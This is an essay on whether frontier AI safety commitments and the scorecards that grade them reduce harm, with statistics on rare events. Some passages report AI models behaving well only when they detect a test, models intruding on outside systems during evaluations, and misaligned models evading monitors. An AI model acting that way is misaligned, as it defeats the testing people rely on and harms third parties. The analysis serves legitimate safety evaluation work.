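# Judging frontier AI safety commitments by risk outcomes

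## What the companies promised and what success would look like

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises that AI companies make about their most capable models, known as frontier models. The companies promise to test these models for dangerous abilities, guard them against misuse and keep them under human control. The first promises, in 2023, were short voluntary statements. Companies then wrote detailed policies, and three American states have since passed laws that build on those policies. Most outside scorecards check whether a company kept its promises. Whether harm becomes less frequent as a result is a separate question, and the evidence on it is scattered across safety tests, incident reports, company records and outside assessments.

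### The commitments and the laws built on them

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

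The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. The first is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find out how it fails. The companies promised to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to closely examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model, and to publish a report with each significant release. Almost all of these commitments are to carry out activities. The companies did not name a level of risk they would refuse to exceed, or say what they would do if red-teaming found something alarming.

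At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework setting out how it would measure the risks of its models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would stay below that threshold. If nothing could keep the risk below it, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The UK government, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), called the agreement "a set of safety outcomes", which fits only loosely because these are still promises about conduct. But outsiders can compare results against a threshold, and the 2023 text had no thresholds.

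A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of them describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. Companies revise these frameworks often, so anyone who compares results over several years is judging them against promises that have changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and in August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*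 (2026) that it would revise its framework.

Many of these frameworks rest on what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, calls if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model can do X, it will have protection Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until the safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights meet a "High" standard. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI judges the help against what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. At the higher "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out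 what adequate safeguards would be.

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It would then have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

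State law now gives some of these promises legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to report certain serious events to the state. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). One large difference is that Illinois also requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois audit and framework requirements do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will examine compliance, so even the strictest of the three laws mainly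 checks whether companies do what they promised.

### From a pledge to less harm

For a pledge to reduce harm, the company has to put a measure in place, the measure has to hold up against people who try to defeat it, and dangerous events have to become rarer as a result. The table traces OpenAI's pledge on biological weapons through these steps. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.

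| Link | In the biological weapons case | An indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model that could help a novice | The published framework states a threshold and what follows from crossing it |
| Measure in place | Refusal training, automatic monitoring of conversations, account bans | OpenAI completes a report on the safeguards before release |
| Measure works under pressure | Skilled testers try to get weapons help anyway | Hours of expert effort per successful jailbreak |
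| Fewer dangerous events | Fewer real users with bad intentions get usable help | Confirmed cases of serious weapons help per million conversations |
| Less harm | Fewer attacks and fewer casualties | Attacks in which a model's help made a difference |

An if-then commitment takes effect only when a model has the dangerous ability it names and someone notices. The ideal experiment described in the Carnegie Endowment primer would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use substitutes. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and treats any one result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. If the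 tests miss a dangerous ability, the company can release the model without the promised safeguards and still keep its commitment as written.

OpenAI says that its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it then set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security. Readers can follow this step from a pledge to a measure in place through the company's announcements, but it is harder to find out how well the measure works. OpenAI proposes judging this by, among other things, how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how long the company takes to patch a newly found jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. It also dropped an older method, rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, and called it flawed, presumably because a model can refuse a plain test question and still answer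 a disguised version of it.

Good results against hired testers do not guarantee fewer dangerous events. Real misusers may be more patient than the testers, or may switch to another company's model with weaker safeguards (displacement). If they switched, OpenAI's figures would improve, but just as many misusers would still get help from an AI model.

### Kinds of indicator

An implementation indicator measures whether a company took a promised step, such as publishing a policy or running a test. An outcome indicator measures what the step was meant to change, such as how often a safeguard fails or how often an incident occurs. In the table, the pledge and the measure in place have implementation indicators, and everything from the pressure tests onward has outcome indicators. Red-team results are a debatable case because they are only test scores and no real attacker took part. They still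 count as outcomes because they depend on how the safeguard performs, so a company cannot get a good result merely by running the test.

Indicators can also be leading, meaning they change before harm occurs, or lagging, meaning they count harm that has occurred. A safeguard that fails a test is a leading indicator (and also an outcome indicator), while deaths in an attack are a lagging one. OpenAI applies both terms to AI systems that improve themselves. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. Its lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement completed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator would leave little doubt about what is happening, but less time to respond. The leading indicator would leave more time, but its usefulness depends on whether it predicts the outcome people fear.

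Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fall somewhere in between. Suppose a user talks a model into giving a workable method for growing a pathogen, and the company's reviewers spot the exchange and close the account before the user has bought any equipment. The count of attacks stays at zero, but the safeguard failed against someone who meant to use the method, which is better evidence than a failure against a tester. Near misses enter the record only when someone notices them, so a rise in their number can mean that the danger has grown or that the company has started looking harder.

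### Incidents, misuse and loss of control

"Fewer bad things" covers three outcomes that need separate measures. An incident is an event with a date and place in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, whether by accident or for any other reason. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. These categories overlap, since a serious case of misuse is also an incident.

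Companies distinguish deliberate misuse from loss of control in much the same way. xAI's framework, which METR quotes, lists malicious use and loss of control as its two major risk categories. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for a malicious user and for a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from what its developers intended. It relies on refusals, monitoring and access limits to stop the malicious user. For the misaligned model it would have to show something else, for example that the model cannot carry out a long plan alone, or that overseers would catch it trying. These safeguards need different tests. Red-teamers can test the overseers, for instance, by training an agent to be as hostile as they like and counting how often the monitors detect it. A single safety score would hide the difference if a company did well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

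### Why harm itself is the hardest thing to observe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. No frontier model has yet caused harm on that scale, and the commitments are meant to ensure that none ever does. OpenAI also tracks a category of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that the tools of 2021 could not have produced the outcome at the same scale or cost, or for the same actors. So there is no earlier rate of AI-assisted catastrophes against which to measure a decline.

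Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the safeguards worked. It could also mean that nobody competent tried, or that would-be attackers got their instructions and then failed in the laboratory. Distinguishing these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the commitment. Because such attacks are so rare, even a long period without one is weak evidence about the underlying danger.

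Waiting for the count to change is not a solution either. OpenAI wrote of biological threats, "We don’t think it’s acceptable to wait and see", as quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. Lawmakers face the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls it an evidence dilemma, because early rules may lock in policies that do not work, while late rules may leave society exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to resolve this dilemma by making companies disclose more of what they know.

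For some risks, there are now real events to count. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, as Ziosi notes, and have gained unauthorized access to outside databases. For biological weapons, the useful evidence still comes from before any harm occurs, from tests of the safeguards and whatever companies catch in their own traffic.

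## What existing scorecards count

Several research groups and non-profits grade AI companies on safety. Some check whether a company did what it promised, and others grade the promises themselves or the company as a whole. Nearly all the marks are based on implementation indicators.

### Checking promises against the public record

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that made the commitments (the 15 from 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator is whether the company has a program to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal model weights. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside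 analysis. They gave a point only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The companies averaged 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, Google scored 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Marks were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. They also did badly on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, averaging 34%. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies have commercial reasons to publish anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

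The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing business practices. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway, and the scorecard cannot separate that part from the rest.

### Grading the promises themselves

A company can also keep every promise in a framework that would not prevent much harm. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung tried to address this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern effectiveness. Credibility is whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and robustness is whether it would still do so if circumstances changed or something went wrong. To judge these, a grader checks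 the document for an explanation of how each measure reduces risk, supporting evidence, and safety margins. The other five cover whether the company is likely to follow its framework and whether outsiders can check.

This is an attempt to predict from a text how well safeguards will work. A careful reader can probably spot a framework that has no chance of working, but it is much harder to tell whether a plausible safeguard will withstand a skilled attacker. Alaga and his co-authors proposed the rubric but did not use it to grade any company.

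Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They thought that a criterion like robustness left open what a company should do to meet it, so they adapted 65 narrower criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is in charge of this work. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

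The researchers read only the frameworks of twelve companies and scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. A company that copied its peers' best-scoring passage on every criterion would score 54%.

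Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. That seems right about the wording of commitments. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

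One criterion that bears directly on outcomes is whether a framework sets a numerical threshold that safeguards against misuse must meet, for example that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. So even an auditor with full access to a company's test results would struggle to say whether the safeguards were as good as promised.

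### Grading the company as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a much wider scope. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms (9), which include benchmark results and serious incidents
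- safety frameworks (4), using indicators that SaferAI developed
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI
- governance and accountability (4), mostly protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10)

Staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain, and the Institute averaged their grades.

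| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
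| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement with the Index that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

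One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board, but the grades barely reflect this. Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework, and its overall grade is the same C+ as in the winter 2025 edition.

### How much of this measures results

Individual indicators show which link in the chain from pledge to harm a scorecard measures. Wang and colleagues, for example, include an indicator for insider threat programs, and only Anthropic earned the point, by stating that it has one. The indicator shows that a measure is in place, but a program that has never caught anyone earns the same point as one that stops every attempt. Measuring the next link would require staging thefts and counting how many the security team stopped.

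The Future of Life Institute has an indicator that tracks whether companies run human uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. According to the reviewers, no company had run one for the flagship models in this edition. This indicator, too, records whether a measure is in place, but risk depends on the size of the uplift. A company could run an excellent trial and find an alarming amount of uplift.

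The Index's record of major safety incidents comes much closer to measuring risk outcomes. It covers publicly reported cases in which a company's product caused serious harm or could have, and how the company responded.

By a rough count, five of the Index's 37 indicators, or about 14%, depend on results. All five are in the current-harms domain. Four are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the fifth is the incident record. The domain's other four indicators cover watermarks, user privacy, military work and protection against fine-tuning (further training that can strip out a model's safeguards). These mostly concern what a company has put in place or whom it works with. Since the six domains count equally, the five results indicators would make up about 9% of the overall grade if the reviewers gave each current-harms indicator the same weight. Counting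 the whole domain as results raises the share to 17%.

The other two scorecards include no results. None of the 30 indicators for the White House commitments is a result, although two call for "robust" watermarking. Stelling and colleagues scored only documents. Their closest criteria to results are the three that cover whether a company offers proof that its protections are good enough. By the published weights, these make up 5% of the total, and no company scored above 50% on any of them.

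The Future of Life Institute deserves credit for including results, which did affect the grades. Reviewers marked xAI down for reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. They also cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides, which lowered the grades of companies with otherwise good benchmark scores. Meta, which has a published framework, got a lower current-harms grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. But Meta lost marks largely over children's safety, and frontier frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, so this is not quite a case of a good framework failing.

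Most incidents in the domain are likewise not the kind the frontier commitments were meant to prevent, and several are allegations that no court has yet decided. A company with more users will also tend to have more reported incidents, so a fair comparison requires dividing the count by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. The Institute itself regards good benchmark scores as a minimum, and one reviewer described passing the tests as "basic functionality".

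Bad results also have only a limited effect on a company's overall grade. If OpenAI had received an F for current harms instead of a C, its score would have dropped from 2.28 to about 1.95, just behind Google DeepMind and still well ahead of Meta.

### What counting steps does well

Anyone can check these scores. Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for each of their 480 scores, and Stelling and colleagues published the passages they relied on, with more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. A company can dispute its score by pointing to a sentence that the graders misread, or it can publish more and ask for a better score.

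The scorecards are also good at catching broken promises. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and never did. They also note that xAI, after committing to share test results, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Wang and colleagues found companies claiming credit they had not earned. Salesforce, for instance, presented its rewards for people who report software flaws as fulfilling a commitment, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

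Repeated scoring can also reveal changes that a company has not advertised. In one version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would monitor released models using, among other things, actual and attempted misuse and statistics from its own monitoring. The next version refers only to "post-market monitoring", and the score on that criterion fell. The change was a loss for anyone interested in outcomes, because the deleted passage had named the records that could show whether the safeguards were working.

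The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure to offset the commercial pressure to put profit ahead of safety. For that purpose, a letter grade is probably more useful than a careful risk estimate with wide error bars.

### Where it misleads

A low score can mean that a company does little or that it discloses little. Wang and colleagues gave zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. The 17% average therefore partly measures secrecy. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators publicly, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker. That is a fair criticism of the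 companies' openness, but the scores still don't show how easy the weights would be to steal.

The same scorecard can also overstate performance. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many of them got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The seven that make such models averaged 84%.

Vague promises are easy to keep. The White House commitments include "protecting children", and researchers gave Meta that point for working with two child-protection organizations, even though they knew that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. They did so because the commitment didn't define success, and they question whether promises this broad mean anything.

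Stelling and colleagues avoid this problem by giving vague wording a lower mark, but a company may have stronger reasons to stay vague. Under California's SB 53, it can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The state could more easily show that a company broke a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% than a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

Companies can also drop a promise before anyone catches them breaking it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework in August no longer contained those thresholds, so someone checking Grok 4 against it would find no breach.

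Deleting a promise lowers a company's score on a scorecard that grades the framework itself, but only slightly. In the SaferAI scheme, the promise to halt development when safeguards fall short makes up about 3% of the total, and Anthropic's old policy got half marks on it. If the graders gave the new policy nothing for pausing and changed no other mark, Anthropic would fall from 34% to about 32%. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and a company may sometimes be right to abandon a rule that it set badly, but the score would fall by the same amount whether or not the change was justified.

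Scorecards are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as evidence once people are rewarded for improving it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. The Index also gives companies some easy ways to raise their scores. Five of its ten information-sharing indicators reward signing, endorsing or submitting something, and one of those five rewards answering the Institute's own survey.

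All three groups acknowledge most of these limits. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether commitments are present, and that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, but none of the three scorecards tests whether companies with high scores later have better results.

### The case for counting steps anyway

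Defenders of this approach can reply that a company controls the steps it takes, such as hiring red-teamers, but much of what follows is outside its control. For example, a terrorist group may try to use its model, or a competitor may release a similar one with no safeguards. Grading companies on attacks would therefore partly reward luck. Wang and colleagues make a similar fairness argument for using only companies' own publications, which let each company influence its score.

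Another reason to grade documents is that they are available now, before a serious accident. Airlines and nuclear plants became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies may not get that chance if the first serious one is irreversible. Somebody therefore has to judge the companies' preparations beforehand. The Future of Life Institute likewise chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists, and it leaves out important measures that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on the security of model weights.

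This is a good argument for using scorecards to hold companies to their word. A company that won't take the steps it promised gives outsiders little reason to trust it on anything harder to check. It is a weaker argument for leaving results out, because companies also control some results. For example, how long an expert needs to break a model's safeguards depends largely on the developer's work, and testers can measure it before anyone gets hurt. Some already rank models this way. Scorecards could include that measurement today, and companies could commit to a target for it in their frameworks.

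The defenders' argument is stronger for catastrophes, because a scorecard that counted them would so far give DeepSeek and Anthropic the same perfect score.

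## What can be inferred from rare events

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, but how reassuring that is depends on how many chances there were for one to happen. A count of smaller events also depends on how hard people looked for them. Simple arithmetic shows how much can be inferred from a count, and it applies to every indicator in the later sections.

### From events to reports

An event enters the statistics only if it happens, someone notices it, and someone reports it. So the number of reports to expect is

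expected reports = exposure × true rate × detection probability × chance of being reported

Exposure could be the number of conversations. The true rate is the number of events per unit of exposure, and detection probability is the chance that someone notices an event that has happened.

Suppose a company improves its safeguards and monitoring in the same year, so that the true rate of dangerous answers halves and the monitors become three times as likely to catch each one.

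| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10 million |
| True rate | 20 per million | 10 per million |
| Dangerous answers | 200 | 100 |
| Detection probability | 10% | 30% |
| Answers the company notices | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of being reported | 50% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 15 |

Reports rise by 50% (½ × 3 = 1.5) although users get half as much dangerous help. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the safeguards had become worse.

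*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing trends instead of absolute numbers. If detection and reporting rates stay the same from one year to the next, they cancel out when an analyst divides one year's reports by the other's. The analyst then doesn't need to know those rates, only how much exposure changed.

But detection and reporting often change. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, so nearly all of the increase in cases came from a few entries that described harm to many people. One of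 those entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

Medicine shows the effect of detection more clearly. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of patients who were taking drugs to prevent blood clots. The share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively the hospitals looked. Some scanned only patients with symptoms, while one group of hospitals scanned everyone twice a week. The patients differed in other ways too, but a nearly fourfold gap is larger than most improvements we could expect from a safety program.

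For self-driving cars, researchers can check news-based counts against compulsory reports. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match), and allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, though California recorded at least one collision in every month. The database's raw count was flat, while its incidents per million miles declined slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

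A company can estimate its detection probability by planting violations in its traffic. If reviewers find 30 out of 100, the probability is about 30% for violations of that kind. Real misusers may hide better, so the probability of detecting them is probably lower.

### What zero events can show

Suppose a model faces n independent trials and has the same chance p of failing each one. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. By convention, analysts rule out any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest failure rate they cannot rule out solves

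(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/n when n independent trials produce no events.

The bound is loose when the sample is small. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluation method made no false detections on 20 test components, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on its false-detection rate (the rule of three gives 15%). The paper counts this as a pass because it had fixed a tolerance of 20% beforehand. Frontier safety frameworks typically set no such tolerance, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out.

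A failure rate that looks small in a test can also mean many failures in use. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model that refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If users sent it a million similar requests, it might answer 3,000 of them. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

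Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Evidence on less serious harm arrived much sooner. After 25.3 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 92% below those against human drivers.

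The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). A clean record over 3,000 trials rules out failure rates above 0.1% if testers catch every failure, but only those above 1% if they catch one in ten. Failures can go unnoticed in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three intrusions by its models only when it went back over 141,006 test runs, and that the two victims it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

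Independent trials are harder to guarantee with an AI model than with a car. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Ten thousand trials without a failure would then mostly show how it behaves when it detects a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point mathematically: if all the results depend on a single strategy that the model adopts once it suspects a test, there is a limit to what any number of tests can reveal.

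The same paper proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, some failure rates are too low for a test with no failures to be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. One way around this is to count borderline answers as failures too, which makes failures common enough to measure. The testers then have to show that borderline failures correlate with serious ones.

Jones and colleagues found another way to estimate risk from a test with no failures. A model that refuses a prompt once might answer it on the thousandth try, so they estimated each prompt's probability of producing the dangerous answer instead of recording a pass or a fail. They rescaled these probabilities so that the highest values rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Then they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to a much larger number of prompts. When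 they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

That's useful for deciding whether to release a model, but a factor of ten could hide a large improvement or a large decline. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but a determined attacker will try to send different ones.

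### How long a change takes to show

Suppose serious incidents happen once a year on average, and a commitment cuts this to one every two years. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

Over five years, the old rate would produce five incidents on average and the halved rate 2.5. Five years of data could easily lead to the wrong conclusion, because two or fewer incidents would have a 12% chance of occurring even if nothing had improved, and four or more would have a 24% chance even if the rate had halved.

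An analyst might accept a 5% risk of announcing an improvement that never happened, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard normal approximation for comparing two equal periods, one before the commitment and one after, gives the number of years needed in each:

T ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)² ≈ 37

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With these values, the analyst needs about 37 years of data from before the commitment and 37 from after it. If the old rate were known exactly, about 20 years of data from after the commitment would be enough, but the first frontier safety framework is only three years old.

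When events are more frequent, detecting a change in their rate takes proportionally less time. If a company cut its incidents from 100 a year to 50, four and a half months of data before and after the cut would be enough. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. This is a strong reason to measure frequent failures, such as successful jailbreaks in tests, as long as they are related to the rare events people fear.

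The calculation also assumes that exposure stays constant, but use of AI models is growing quickly. A count per million conversations (or per million hours of agent work) is therefore better than a count per year.

### When one event outweighs all the others

Some events are much worse than others, though the analysis so far has counted them all equally. For certain kinds of harm, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, the largest event can outweigh all the rest combined.

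Suppose 999 incidents in every 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million. But someone who has seen 100 incidents has a 90% chance of having seen only the $1 million ones, in which case they would estimate the average at $1 million. That estimate would look very reliable because every incident on record cost the same.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, whose battle deaths ranged from 1,000 to more than 16 million. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the chance of a war of size x is proportional to x^(−α). He estimated α at 1.53. If war sizes followed a pure power law with α below 2, their average would never stabilize, because a war large enough to shift it would eventually occur.

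Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939, from one every 6.2 years to one every 12.8 years. This drop could be due to chance, although many people take it as evidence that the world has become more peaceful. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet. The pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. He concludes that any change in the risk cannot have been dramatic.

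A war cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average death toll is finite, but the recorded average can still be far too low. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, adjusted for that ceiling and found a true average considerably above the recorded one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts it at three times the recorded average or more. Pandemics are closer to the risks that frontier commitments address, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) calls their average death toll "meaningless for inference".

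Nobody knows whether harm from AI follows the same pattern, because there have been too few serious cases to fit a curve. But the frameworks mainly cover pandemics, large cyberattacks and loss of control, and it would be surprising if losses from these had thin tails. If the tails are heavy, past losses could be misleading. A company could eliminate most of its everyday incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, or greatly reduce that risk while its average yearly losses stayed the same.

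### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfectly measured change in risk may have little to do with the commitment. Models become more capable, more people use them, and attackers learn from one another. The effect of a commitment is a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it:

effect of the commitment = observed risk − counterfactual risk

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% when a company adopts a commitment and 3% two years later, because its models have improved. Without the commitment it would have been 5%, so the commitment has lowered the risk by two percentage points even though the risk has tripled. A critic who compares only the two years would call the commitment a failure. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, for example if risk falls because the police arrest the main group of attackers and the company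 credits its commitment.

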